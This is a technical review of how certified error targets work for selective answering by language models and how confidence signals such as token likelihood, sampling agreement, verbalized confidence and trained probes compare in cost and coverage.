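# Which language-model confidence signals give the most coverage at a certified error target

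## What an error certificate promises, and why any signal can be used

In selective answering, a language model answers some questions and abstains on the rest. For each question, the system produces a candidate answer and a confidence signal, a number that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. It releases the answer only if the signal exceeds a threshold. The signal can come from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer, the agreement among several sampled answers, a percentage the model states when asked, or a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Some of the withheld answers would have been right, so abstaining is worthwhile when a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, for instance when a model copies drug names out of clinical notes and no later step would catch a mistake.

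Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) sets out the two usual ways of posing the problem: minimize selective risk at a required coverage, or maximize coverage under a ceiling on selective risk. Error certificates use the second version, and the ceiling is the target, written α.

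An operator can only estimate the true selective risk at a given threshold from a calibration set, a collection of labelled questions drawn like the future ones, and the estimate can be too low by chance. In the experiments on language-model judges in *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), thresholds picked on observed error alone often missed the target. A certificate therefore uses a statistical test, which also requires a failure probability δ, the accepted chance of certifying a threshold whose true selective risk is above α. With α and δ both at 10%, at least nine calibration sets in ten lead either to a threshold at which no more than 10% of released answers are wrong in the long run, or to no threshold at all.

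This procedure gives a valid guarantee for any confidence signal, even a very poor one, but the coverage that remains afterwards differs between signals.

### The procedure

Jung and colleagues use the version below. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) applies the same scan to extraction, classification and short answers, with different bounds in step 4.

1. Fix the model, the prompt, the sampling settings and the signal. Fix α, δ and a list of thresholds (Kotte takes 200 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1).
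2. Run the system on the calibration questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and sort the answers by confidence.
3. At each threshold, count the accepted answers, n, and the wrong ones among them, k.
4. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate above that threshold. The exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the highest error rate at which k or fewer errors in n answers would still have probability δ.
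5. Start at the strictest threshold. If the bound is at or below α, move to the next looser one. Stop at the first failure and deploy the last threshold that passed. If none passed, abstain on everything.

Suppose that at some threshold the system accepts 200 calibration answers and 10 of them are wrong, an observed error of 5%. If the true error rate were 7.60%, 10% of calibration sets of this size would contain ten or fewer errors, so the upper bound at δ = 0.1 is 7.60%. (Statistical software can compute this bound as the 90% quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 = 11 and n − k = 190.) The threshold therefore passes a 10% target but fails a 5% target, even though the observed error is 5%.

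An equivalent way to run the test is to assume that the true error rate only just misses the target, then calculate the probability of seeing so few errors. If the true rate were 10%, the probability of ten or fewer errors in 200 accepted answers would be about 0.8%, which is well under δ, so this result certifies a 10% target. It doesn't certify a 5% target, because the probability would be 58% if the true rate were 5%. With 200 accepted answers, the most errors allowed are 14 for a 10% target and 5 for a 5% target.

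The choice of bound matters a good deal at these sample sizes. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, offer both the exact bound and a simpler one based on Hoeffding's inequality, which adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the observed error, however low that error is. For 10 errors in 200, this adds 7.6 percentage points and gives a bound of 12.6%, so data that meet the 10% target under the exact bound fail it under the simpler one. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, an early source for such certificates, preferred the exact numerical bound as the tightest available. Two papers can therefore report different coverage for the same signal on the same answers because one used a looser bound.

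### How many answers a certificate needs

A small sample of accepted answers can be too small to certify the error target, even if it contains no errors. If the true error rate were α, the chance of seeing no errors in n accepted answers would be (1 − α)ⁿ. This chance must be at most δ, so n must be at least ln δ / ln(1 − α), rounded up. A single error raises the required n by roughly 70%.

| Target α | Fewest accepted answers with no error (δ = 0.1) | Fewest with one error |
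|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 38 |
| 5% | 45 | 77 |
| 2% | 114 | 194 |

Only accepted answers count toward this minimum, so the calibration set has to be larger. If a tenth of the questions score above the signal's threshold, a 2% target requires at least about 1,140 labelled questions. Strict targets also depend heavily on the answers the signal ranks as most certain, because one wrong answer among them has to be offset by dozens of correct ones.

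*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports counts from a real certification split that show how the error bound depends on the number of accepted answers. The paper bounds two different error rates and splits a δ of 0.1 equally between them. At δ = 0.05, 41 accepted answers without an error gave an upper bound of 7%, and 22 without an error gave 13%. Another rule made 8 errors in 22 answers, an observed rate of 36%, but missed a target of 50% because its upper bound was 56%. In a case like that, the certificate is missing mostly because there is too little data.

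### Testing many thresholds without paying for each

The binomial bound is valid for one threshold. If an operator computes it at a hundred thresholds and keeps the passing one that accepts the most answers, each threshold is another chance to pass by luck, so the failure probability can exceed δ.

The crude remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each of M thresholds at δ/M. The 10 errors in 200, with their probability of 0.8%, would still pass with up to 12 thresholds but not with 13. More error-free answers are needed too. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, calculate that a 10% target requires 44 of them with ten thresholds, twice the number for a single test. *I-CALM* (2026), a paper on prompting models to abstain, applied the correction with 101 thresholds and δ = 0.05 to the stated confidence of GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions, using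 a fifth of the data for calibration. At a 10% target, the system rejected every answer. At 20%, with the plainest prompt, it answered 20% of the held-out questions and got 13% of those wrong, well below the permitted error. Geifman and El-Yaniv's earlier algorithm needs a smaller correction because it searches for a threshold instead of testing every one on a list. It halves the range of candidates at each step, which takes about ten tests for a thousand calibration examples, and divides δ by ten.

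The scan in step 5 avoids the division. Statisticians call it fixed-sequence testing, and Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, made it part of a general method for certifying machine-learning systems. We don't know which threshold, going from strict to loose, is the first whose true selective risk exceeds α, but its position depends only on the population of questions and not on the calibration sample. The scan tests thresholds in that order and stops at the first failure, so it can certify any such threshold only if this first one passes. A false certificate therefore requires one particular test to go wrong, which happens with probability at most δ. The argument doesn't require the error rate to rise steadily as the threshold loosens, a point both Kotte and *I-CALM* emphasize.

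A steady rise does help coverage. If errors cluster among the most confident answers, the scan stops there and never reaches looser thresholds that might have been safe. Sparse data at the top can also stop the scan, because a threshold that accepts only seven answers cannot certify a 10% error rate even if all seven are correct. Kotte therefore skips thresholds with fewer than 20 accepted answers, and Angelopoulos and colleagues, in their image-classification example, skip those with fewer than 25. Skipping them keeps the certificate valid because the rule uses only the confidence values, not the labels. The scan can also start at several preset thresholds, with δ divided among them.

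The scan needs a list of thresholds and a testing order, both chosen without looking at the calibration results. Published procedures do not always meet this requirement. Dong and Shinnou's theorem covers a preset grid of K thresholds, each tested at δ/K. It does not cover their printed algorithm, which runs through the calibration scores themselves, tests each at the full δ, and keeps the loosest that passes, even if stricter ones failed. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, examine a related shortcut that takes the largest calibration score at which the observed errors stay under the target with a small cushion. They construct a distribution of questions for which this rule fails to meet the error target.

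### Why validity does not depend on the signal

Consider any rule that turns a question and its answer into a number, with any threshold fixed beforehand. Every future question then has one of three outcomes: its answer is withheld, released and right, or released and wrong. Calibration questions have the same outcomes with the same probabilities, independently of one another. Each released calibration answer is therefore wrong with the same probability, which is the true selective risk at that threshold, so the number of errors among n released answers follows a binomial distribution. Dong and Shinnou, *I-CALM*, and Chen and Li all give this proof in nearly the same form. It holds whatever the number means, even if a confidence of 0.9 doesn't go with 90% accuracy or higher confidence doesn't go with fewer errors.

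A bad signal reduces coverage but does not invalidate the certificate. If the signal is pure noise, every threshold selects a random sample of the answers, so selective risk always equals the base error μ (the error rate when the model answers everything). Where μ exceeds α, the only valid rule is then to abstain on every question, as Kotte points out. A signal that ranks answers backwards fails at the first threshold. Jung and colleagues state explicitly that their guarantee holds for any roughly monotone confidence measure, and that coverage depends on how good the measure is.

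The argument's most fragile condition in practice is that calibration questions must come from the same population as future ones. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and deployed on another with a base error above the target, error exceeded the target at the certified threshold in 14 of 16 transfers. The binomial step also requires the calibration questions to be independent draws. Rewordings of the same question are not independent, so Chen and Li count each family of related problems once.

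The signal must also be fixed before anyone uses the calibration labels. Otherwise, a classifier with enough capacity could memorise the calibration set and give low confidence to exactly the answers that were wrong. There would be no errors above a middling threshold, so the test would certify almost any target, even though the classifier might be useless on new questions. Kotte proves that a signal learned on separate data keeps the guarantee. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) likewise splits its labelled data between training the signal and calibrating. Training a signal therefore uses up labels that could all go to calibration if the signal were ready-made.

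Choosing among signals is a mild form of the same problem. Someone who certifies six signals on one calibration set and deploys the one with the highest coverage has run six tests. They should either test each signal at δ/6 or choose the signal on separate data. Chen and Li add that a table of many certified configurations has no joint guarantee across its rows.

Finally, a certificate is only as reliable as its labels, as Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) stress in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*. The test bounds the rate of answers that the grading procedure would mark wrong, which can differ from the true error rate because graders make mistakes.

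### Three targets that share the letter α

Everything so far concerns selective risk, held below α with probability 1 − δ. Papers on language models also use α for at least two other targets.

A certificate can bound the marginal error rate, which is the share of all questions that the system answers and gets wrong. Abstentions don't count as errors. The usual method, conformal risk control, holds this rate at or below α on average over calibration sets, with no separate failure probability δ. For n calibration questions, the threshold is just above the confidence of the j-th most confident wrong answer, where j is (n + 1)α rounded down. With 500 questions and α = 10%, j is 50, so at most 49 wrong calibration answers get through. The proof pools the new question with the calibration questions. At most j of these n + 1 questions would be released errors if they were the new one. Each is equally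 likely to be the new one, so the chance of releasing a wrong answer is at most j/(n + 1). This bound doesn't depend on the number of accepted answers.

The other is the false discovery rate, which Gui and colleagues control. It is the share of wrong answers among those the system accepts from a batch of new questions, averaged over repeated draws of the data. The share counts as zero if the system accepts none. Their method keeps this average below α. In effect, it uses the calibration set to estimate how many wrong answers in the batch lie above a cut-off, divides that by the number of batch answers above the cut-off, and takes the loosest cut-off at which the ratio is within α. The false discovery rate resembles selective risk, but a particular calibration set may leave the system's error rate above α as long as the average stays below it. Since the method needs no margin for an unlucky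 draw, it will tend to leave more coverage when calibration data are scarce.

A limit on marginal error is a much weaker requirement than either. Marginal error equals coverage multiplied by selective risk, so a system can meet the limit by answering fewer questions, even if its answers are no more accurate. For example, a model with a base error of 30% and a signal that carries no information can meet a 10% target by answering a random third of the questions, although about 30% of those answers will still be wrong.

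| Target, at α = 10% | What stays below α | Coverage of an uninformative signal, μ = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Selective risk | Errors among answered questions, with probability 1 − δ | None |
| False discovery rate | Errors among accepted answers, averaged over draws of the data | Almost none |
| Marginal error rate | Errors among all questions, on average | About one third |

If the signal is pure noise, no threshold meets a 10% selective-risk target, because any random subset of the answers is about 30% wrong. The system therefore answers no questions, apart from the occasional false certificate that δ allows. Controlling the false discovery rate gives practically the same result. In experiments by Gui and colleagues on an older model, OPT-13B, the system accepted almost no answers at small α using either of two weak signals. Under the marginal target, the system may answer a random third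 of the questions, because a third of 30% is 10%, even though about 30% of the answers it releases are still wrong. In a calibration set of 500, for example, about 150 answers are wrong and noise spreads them evenly through the ranking, so the 50th wrong answer, which brings the errors to 10% of the set, appears about a third of the way down.

So 33% coverage can be worthless under one target but might require an excellent signal under another. The gap also appears with a real signal. Chen and Li ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on competition mathematics with a marginal target of 6.5%. On one problem set, it answered 41.0% of the questions and was wrong on 7.1% of all questions. That is slightly over the target, which can happen in any single test because the guarantee is about the average. Of the answers it gave, 17% were wrong, so a certificate for selective risk at 6.5% would have rejected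 that threshold.

Papers do not name these targets consistently, so the name alone does not show which one a paper uses. Kotte uses "conformal risk control" for a procedure that bounds selective risk with probability 1 − δ, whereas Chen and Li, and also Liu and colleagues, use it for control of the marginal rate on average. Dong and Shinnou describe selective risk as a marginal false discovery rate. Wang and colleagues use another version, the expected number of accepted errors divided by the expected number of accepted answers, with both expectations taken over calibration sets as well as future questions. The safest way to tell the targets apart is to check whether errors are a share of the questions answered or of all the questions asked.

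## How each confidence signal is computed and what it costs

An error certificate works with any confidence signal, so the choice of signal depends first on what the operator can access. Someone who runs an open-weight model can read its internal activations and the probability of every token it writes, while a customer of a commercial model may get only text. Computing a signal can require nothing beyond the answer itself or as many as fifty samples per question. The running example is the question "Which city hosted the 1912 Summer Olympics?" The correct answer is Stockholm.

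### Token likelihood and token margin

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next. For a question q and an answer made of tokens t₁ to t_L, the summed log-likelihood adds the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer:

S = log p(t₁ | q) + log p(t₂ | q, t₁) + … + log p(t_L | q, t₁, …, t_L₋₁)

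S is the logarithm of the probability that the model writes exactly this answer. The length-averaged log-likelihood is S / L. Kotte uses exp(S / L), the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which lies between 0 and 1 and ranks answers in the same order as S / L.

The sum and the average of token log-probabilities can rank answers differently. Suppose one answer is a single token with probability 0.6. Another has four tokens. Its first token settles the content and also has probability 0.6, and the other three complete the phrase with probabilities of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.95. The sum ranks the longer answer lower because each extra token reduces its total probability, which ends up at 0.49. The average ranks it higher because the three easy tokens raise its geometric mean to 0.84, even though the token that settles the content is no more probable than the short answer.

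For multiple-choice questions, the model doesn't have to generate any text. Phalod (2026, *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*) computes a log-likelihood s for each option and picks the option with the highest s. The confidence is exp(s) for that option divided by the sum of exp(s) over all options. If s is summed over an option's tokens, this is the chosen option's share of the listed options' total probability.

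To compute token margin, Kotte takes the difference between the log-probabilities of the two most likely tokens at each position, averages it over the answer, and maps the average to a value between 0 and 1 with the logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). For a one-token answer with probability 0.6 and a runner-up at 0.2, the difference is ln 3, or about 1.10, which the logistic function maps to 0.75.

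All these signals use token probabilities from the run that produces or scores the answer, so they need no extra model calls or labels. They measure how strongly the model favours one particular wording. "Stockholm" and "It was Stockholm" split the probability of the same answer, so a correct answer with many possible phrasings can have a modest likelihood, while a mistake that is common in the training text can have a high one. Once the model has written out its reasoning and conclusion, the final answer tends to follow with a probability near 1, even if the reasoning was unsound.

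### Agreement among repeated samples

Sampling signals can be computed from text alone. The operator asks the same question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary, and measures how much they agree. For example, ten samples might contain "Stockholm" six times, "Stockholm, Sweden" once, "Helsinki" twice and "London" once.

Self-consistency is the share of samples that agree on the most common answer. *NoisyCoconut* (2026) recounts that the original 2023 method chose an answer by sampling several chains of reasoning and taking a majority vote on the final answer. The winning answer's share of the vote later also became a confidence signal. In the example, this share is 0.6 if only identical strings count as agreement, and 0.7 if "Stockholm, Sweden" counts as the same answer as "Stockholm".

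Kotte instead starts with a greedy answer, which the model produces by taking the most likely token at every step, and computes confidence as the share of ten further samples that match it. If the greedy answer were "Helsinki", the system's answer would be "Helsinki" with confidence 0.2, whereas a majority vote would give "Stockholm" with confidence 0.7. Changing the signal can therefore change the answer, and with it the base error. Liu and colleagues avoid this by keeping the answer fixed while they compare six signals.

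Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are. It takes four steps:

1. Sample K answers.
2. Take the answers in turn and compare each with one member of every existing group. A language model or a smaller specialised model judges whether each of the two answers entails the other, meaning that if one is true the other must be true as well.
3. If the entailment holds in both directions, add the answer to that group. If no group fits, start a new one.
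4. Compute each group's share of the samples, p, and then the entropy H = −Σ p ln p, summed over the groups.

Step 2 requires entailment in both directions because a specific answer often entails a vaguer one. "Stockholm" entails "a city in Sweden", but "a city in Sweden" doesn't entail "Stockholm", so the two answers stay in separate groups. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) uses a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to group the ten answers instead of comparing them in pairs.

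In the example, the shares by meaning are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Entropy is zero when all ten samples agree and ln 10, about 2.30, when all ten differ. High entropy means low confidence, so the operator has to reverse the scale. Kotte divides the entropy by its maximum and subtracts the result from 1, which would give 0.65 here.

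Two simpler signals use the same groups. The degree measure is the sum of the squared shares, Σ p², here 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. It equals the chance that two samples, drawn at random from the ten with replacement, belong to the same group. The name comes from a network in which samples that agree are linked, and a sample's degree is its number of links. The other signal is the number of groups, and fewer groups mean higher confidence.

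| Signal | Grouped by exact string | Grouped by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Group sizes | 6, 2, 1, 1 | 7, 2, 1 |
| Self-consistency | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.09 | 0.80 |
| Degree measure | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Number of groups | 4 | 3 |

Grouping answers by string makes the model look less certain about the city than it is. The effect is larger for questions whose answers have many phrasings, so it distorts the ranking as well as the values. Kotte's semantic entropy groups by exact match, and Kotte attributes the signal's poor results to this. In structured tasks, the way agreement is measured has to fit the output. For extraction, Kotte adds a signal equal to the lowest agreement on any single entity, and Liu and colleagues group database queries by the results they return.

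Even with identical groups, the signals can rank two questions differently. Suppose ten samples split 7–1–1–1 on one question and 6–4 on another. Self-consistency gives the first question higher confidence, 0.7 against 0.6. Entropy gives the second higher confidence because its samples are less scattered (0.67 against 0.94, where lower is more confident). The degree measure is 0.52 for both. Only labelled data can show whether one strong rival answer or several weak ones is the worse sign for a given model and task.

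The sampling temperature, which controls randomness, also affects the signal. Kotte samples at 0.7, while Podolak and Verma sample at 1.0. If a model gives three one-token answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at temperature 1.0, lowering the temperature to 0.7 raises the leading answer's probability to about 0.81. The temperature therefore has to stay the same after calibration.

All these signals measure the spread of the model's output. Spread is a reasonable guide to correctness when the model is guessing, because guesses tend to differ from one another. It fails when the model has learned something false and repeats it every time, because the samples then agree just as they would for a well-known fact.

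### Granularity and ties

With ten samples, the share that match a greedy answer can take only eleven values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The majority version uses the share in the largest group, which can't be empty, so it has ten possible values. Entropy has at most 42, because it depends only on the group sizes and there are 42 ways to divide ten samples by size. Using 200 thresholds doesn't help, because most neighbouring thresholds accept exactly the same answers.

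Entropy's extra values don't help separate the most confident answers. Majority self-consistency, entropy, the degree measure and the number of groups all reach their most confident value when every sample falls into one group, so a threshold on any of these signals has to accept all unanimous answers or none.

This matters most for strict targets. Suppose that 200 of 500 calibration questions produce unanimous samples and that 12 of those 200 answers are wrong, an observed error of 6%. Even the strictest threshold, which accepts only those 200 answers, then fails a 5% target, so the certification scan stops and the system answers nothing. A finer signal might pick out 120 of the 200 answers with only one error, which is enough to certify 5% and gives 24% coverage. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) reports a real failure of this kind, in which no threshold on self-consistency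 left a low-risk set of database queries.

More samples break some of the ties. If a model gives its favourite answer 95% of the time, ten samples will be unanimous in 60% of cases and fifty samples in only 8%. But if it gives that answer 99% of the time, fifty samples will be unanimous in 61% of cases. More samples also reduce noise. When the true share is 0.7, the observed share has a standard deviation of 0.14 with ten samples and 0.06 with fifty. *NoisyCoconut* also mentions kernel language entropy, which generalizes semantic entropy by replacing the yes-or-no grouping with degrees of similarity. It can separate answers that differ in wording, but ten identical strings would still tie.

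Breaking ties at random only adds noise, so it doesn't lower the error rate. Breaking them with a continuous signal, such as token likelihood, can lower it if the signal helps predict which of the tied answers are correct.

Ties can also make a risk–coverage curve misleading. Software often sorts the answers by confidence and computes the error after each one, even partway through a group of tied answers, where no threshold can separate them. The curve then depends partly on the order of the answers in the data file. Phalod computes curves this way, but with signals built from token probabilities, which rarely tie exactly.

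Another kind of tie occurs when two groups share first place, and the system then needs a rule for choosing which answer to release. This happened in 53 of 12,192 cases in Liu and colleagues' data, which had fifty samples per question. They checked that changing the rule would barely affect their results. Such ties are likely to be more common with ten samples.

### Verbalized confidence

An operator can ask the model how sure it is. Podolak and Verma prompt the model to think step by step, give a final answer and state a confidence between 0% and 100%. A program then reads the number from the text. This method needs no token probabilities or labels, and the model can state its confidence in the same call as the answer.

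A single confidence score is too coarse for a long answer. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, have the model split its answer into short factual claims, then score its confidence in each claim in a single prompt. This takes two calls, one to split the answer and one to score the claims, however many claims there are.

A percentage can take 101 whole-number values, but a model may use only a few of them. If it gives 95% for nearly every answer, the ties are as bad as those from ten samples. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) classified Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 80B Think as showing "blanket confidence", and their accuracy stayed flat as coverage fell.

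It isn't clear what a stated percentage measures. According to Podolak and Verma, the model might be putting an internal estimate of its uncertainty into words, or it might only be summarizing the alternatives it wrote down while reasoning. They favour the second explanation, partly because a separate model that read only the reasoning could predict errors almost as well. Either way, the percentage is generated text and doesn't have to obey the rules of probability. Podolak and Verma cite earlier work in which a model could give one answer with 100% confidence and, in another sample, a different answer to the same question with 95%.

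### Self-verification

Self-verification also asks the model about its own answer, but it reads a probability instead of a written number. Phalod's procedure is as follows:

1. Let the model choose an answer.
2. Show the same model the question and its proposed answer, and ask whether the answer is correct, True or False.
3. Without generating any text, read the probabilities of the next token. Add up those for common forms of "True", such as versions in capitals or with a leading space, and do the same for "False".
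4. Divide the total for "True" by the sum of the two totals.

If the forms of "True" have a combined probability of 0.62 and those of "False" 0.18, the confidence is 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.18), or about 0.78. The signal needs token probabilities and one short extra call, but no labels. The confidence is nearly continuous, so ties are rare.

If an interface returns only text, an operator could ask the True-or-False question ten times and count the True answers. This takes ten calls instead of one and again limits the score to eleven values.

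Self-verification measures how plausible a model rates its own answer. It may catch a slip in reasoning, because judging an answer is a different task from producing one. But if the model lacks the relevant fact or has learned it wrongly, the check relies on the same faulty knowledge. The result also depends on how the question is worded.

### Trained probes

While a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. A trained probe is a small classifier that takes one such list, h, and predicts whether the model's answer is correct. The usual choice is logistic regression:

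confidence = σ(w · h + b)

Here w holds one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function used for token margin. To train the probe, the operator runs the model on a set of questions, marks each answer right or wrong, and finds the weights that best predict the marks. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of probe on activations from the prompt.

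Once trained, the probe adds little computation, because the model computes the activations anyway and the classifier only takes one weighted sum of them. A probe that uses only the prompt can trigger an abstention before the model generates any text. The method requires access to the activations and labelled answers beyond those used for calibration. Each list of activations has thousands of entries, so training normally penalises large weights to keep the probe from memorising a few hundred labels.

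A semantic-entropy probe has the same form but a different training target. For each training question, the operator samples several answers, computes their semantic entropy, and marks it as high or low. The probe learns to predict that mark from the activations, so it needs no correctness labels. After training, it estimates semantic entropy from one run of the model, whereas computing it directly would take ten samples and a round of grouping. At best, the probe reproduces semantic entropy, so it also fails to detect mistakes that the model repeats consistently.

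A correctness probe is the only signal here trained on right and wrong answers. It may therefore separate answers that tie under every sampling signal, as Phillips and colleagues found for answers with zero entropy. But a probe can score well by detecting subjects on which the model is often wrong, and that pattern may not hold for questions from another source. A probe that uses only the prompt also gives the same confidence to a right and a wrong answer to the same question, because it predicts only whether the model tends to get such questions right.

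### Calls, tokens and labels

The table lists what each signal needs beyond one ordinary answer. The last column leaves out the calibration labels, which every signal needs.

| Signal | Access | Extra model calls per question | Correctness labels to build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token likelihood, token margin | Token probabilities | None | None |
| Self-consistency | Text | About 10 samples | None |
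| Semantic entropy, degree measure, number of groups | Text | About 10 samples, plus grouping | None |
| Verbalized confidence | Text | None, or one follow-up | None |
| Self-verification | Token probabilities | One short call | None |
| Correctness probe | Activations | None | A separate training set |
| Semantic-entropy probe | Activations | None after training | None |

Ten samples per question is common, but the number varies. Liu and colleagues drew fifty for each of 508 questions, or 25,400 generated queries for one run of one model. Kotte drew ten from each of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, but used only greedy answers from the largest model, which has 72 billion, so there are no sampling results for it. Jung and colleagues vary the prompt to simulate several human annotators, instead of relying on random sampling.

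The number of calls can be a poor measure of compute because answers differ so much in length. Podolak and Verma measured about 15 tokens per question for a short answer with a stated confidence, and about 218 for ten short answers used to compute semantic entropy. When they made the model reason before stating its confidence, a single answer used about 223 tokens, roughly as many as the ten samples. Comparisons of signals should therefore include the number of tokens each one used, because a signal's advantage may come from a larger token budget rather than from its formula.

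The operator also pays for the signal on every calibration question. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists both models at $40 per million output tokens. If each sample takes 1,000 tokens, including the reasoning, ten samples cost $0.40 per question. Calibrating on 1,000 questions therefore costs $400, and each user question after that costs another $0.40. Token likelihood would add nothing to the price of an answer if the interface returned it.

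### What commercial interfaces allow

Access to token probabilities has become inconsistent. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference for one of the company's developer interfaces, describes a setting that returns the log-probability of each output token and of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. That would be enough to compute token likelihood and token margin, and usually self-verification. The same interface can return up to 128 answers to one request, and OpenAI charges for the tokens in all of them. But support for the interface's settings differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models.

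Reasoning can make log-probabilities unavailable on OpenAI's models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes a GPT-5 series error message that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", but reports getting some from GPT-5.1. A post in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, traces the restriction to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, log-probabilities and the temperature setting work only with reasoning effort set to "none". All these models are older than the GPT-6 series, so an operator should test the exact model and settings before building a system on token probabilities.

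Anthropic's interface for Claude Fable 5.2 is more restrictive. According to the migration guide, developers should leave out the sampling controls temperature, top-p and top-k. The model's reasoning is always on, and the list of baseline settings has no option for token probabilities. An operator can still send the same question ten times, but only at the default level of randomness, and must pay for a new round of reasoning each time.

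Trained probes need a model whose weights the operator can run, because these commercial interfaces don't return activations. Verbalized confidence and the sampling signals are therefore the dependable options for a closed model with reasoning switched on.

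## What a signal must do to raise coverage: the theory

### Only the order of the answers counts

Thresholding only compares each confidence value with a cut-off. If an operator squares every confidence between 0 and 1 and squares the cut-off too, the system releases the same answers and makes the same errors. The same is true of any transformation that keeps higher values higher. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, build this into their definition of a "proper" uncertainty score, which requires only that an input with a lower chance of error get a lower score than one with a higher chance.

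Recalibration can therefore make confidences more accurate without raising coverage. Suppose a model states 95% confidence for answers that are right 70% of the time, and 90% for answers that are right 55% of the time. Replacing 95% with 70% and 90% with 55% makes the confidences accurate but still ranks the first group above the second, so coverage doesn't change. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of labelled images, with networks of three sizes. Temperature scaling, the most common recalibration method, made the confidences much more accurate but hardly moved the risk–coverage curve. Averaging five separately trained networks, which reorders the answers, improved the curve most.

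Temperature scaling can slightly change how questions rank by confidence. It divides the model's raw scores for the options by a constant before turning them into probabilities, and the effect on the top option depends on how the remaining probability is split among the other options. Suppose one question has two options with probabilities 0.60 and 0.40, and another has four with 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15. The first question's top option has the higher probability. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, which changes the top probabilities to 0.69 and 0.82 and reverses the order. Rabanser and Papernot accept that such reordering can help, but only slightly.

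Recalibration can also lower coverage by creating ties. Histogram binning gives every answer within an interval the same confidence. Isotonic regression has a milder form of this problem because it fits a step function, and all the answers on one step tie. Rabanser and Papernot nonetheless list it among the methods that preserve order.

The values matter in one other way, because they determine which answers the thresholds can separate. Kotte's 200 evenly spaced thresholds are about 0.005 apart. If 40% of the answers have a token likelihood above 0.995 but below 1, no threshold falls among them, and the scan has to accept or reject them all together. Stretching the top of the scale would solve this without changing the order of the answers. Placing the thresholds at percentiles of the signal would also solve it, with the percentiles measured on separate questions that need no labels.

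Reordering is worthwhile when accuracy doesn't rise steadily with confidence. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-4, an older model, as a judge of other models' answers. Human annotators did not always agree with it more often when it was more confident. The paper treats a steady rise as an assumption behind the certificate, although only coverage depends on it. Kotte proves that the best rule using only a signal's value applies a threshold to the average error at each value. If answers with 0.95 confidence are wrong more often than answers with 0.85, an operator can learn that from separate labelled data and rank the 0.85 answers first.

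### The best signal is the true probability of being correct

The classical version of the problem assigns a penalty to abstaining. Chow worked out in 1970 that the best policy is to answer whenever the expected penalty for an error is below the penalty for abstaining. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for an abstention, the system should answer when the chance of error is under 20%.

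A certificate sets an error target instead of a penalty for each rejected answer. Franc and colleagues prove that the best policy still accepts answers in order of their chance of error, lowest first, until the average chance of error among accepted answers reaches the target. If a policy accepted some answers while rejecting an equal number of safer ones, swapping them would lower the error at the same coverage and leave room to accept more answers.

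It helps to think of the target as a budget. At a 10% target, each accepted answer brings an allowance of 0.10 errors and uses up its own chance of error. Take 1,000 questions of three kinds, where nothing the operator can measure separates questions of the same kind:

| Kind | Questions | Chance of error | Effect of accepting all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 400 | 2% | Saves 32 errors |
| Medium | 300 | 15% | Uses 15 |
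| Hard | 300 | 60% | Uses 150 |

After answering the easy and medium questions, the system has 17 errors of its allowance left. Each hard question uses 0.5 of an error, so the system can answer 34 of them. That makes 734 answers with 73.4 expected errors, or 73.4% coverage at an expected error rate of exactly 10%. Since the hard questions are indistinguishable, the system has to choose the 34 at random, as Franc and colleagues' solution does. An ordinary threshold accepts either all the hard questions or none, so it has to stop at 70% coverage.

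The cut-off in this example falls among answers that are wrong 60% of the time, because the target limits the average error rate, not the chance of error for each answer. An operator who required every answer to have a 90% chance of being correct would release only the 400 easy ones. So 1 − α is usually the wrong threshold, even when the probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

The "true probability" depends on the information behind the signal. For a signal computed from ten samples, the best possible value is the share of correct answers among all questions whose samples split the same way. Activations may distinguish questions that the samples cannot, so adding them could raise coverage even if the first signal was perfectly calibrated. A signal can be perfectly calibrated and still have no ability to rank answers, as when it gives 0.70 to every answer from a model that is right 70% of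 the time.

### The same result as a likelihood ratio

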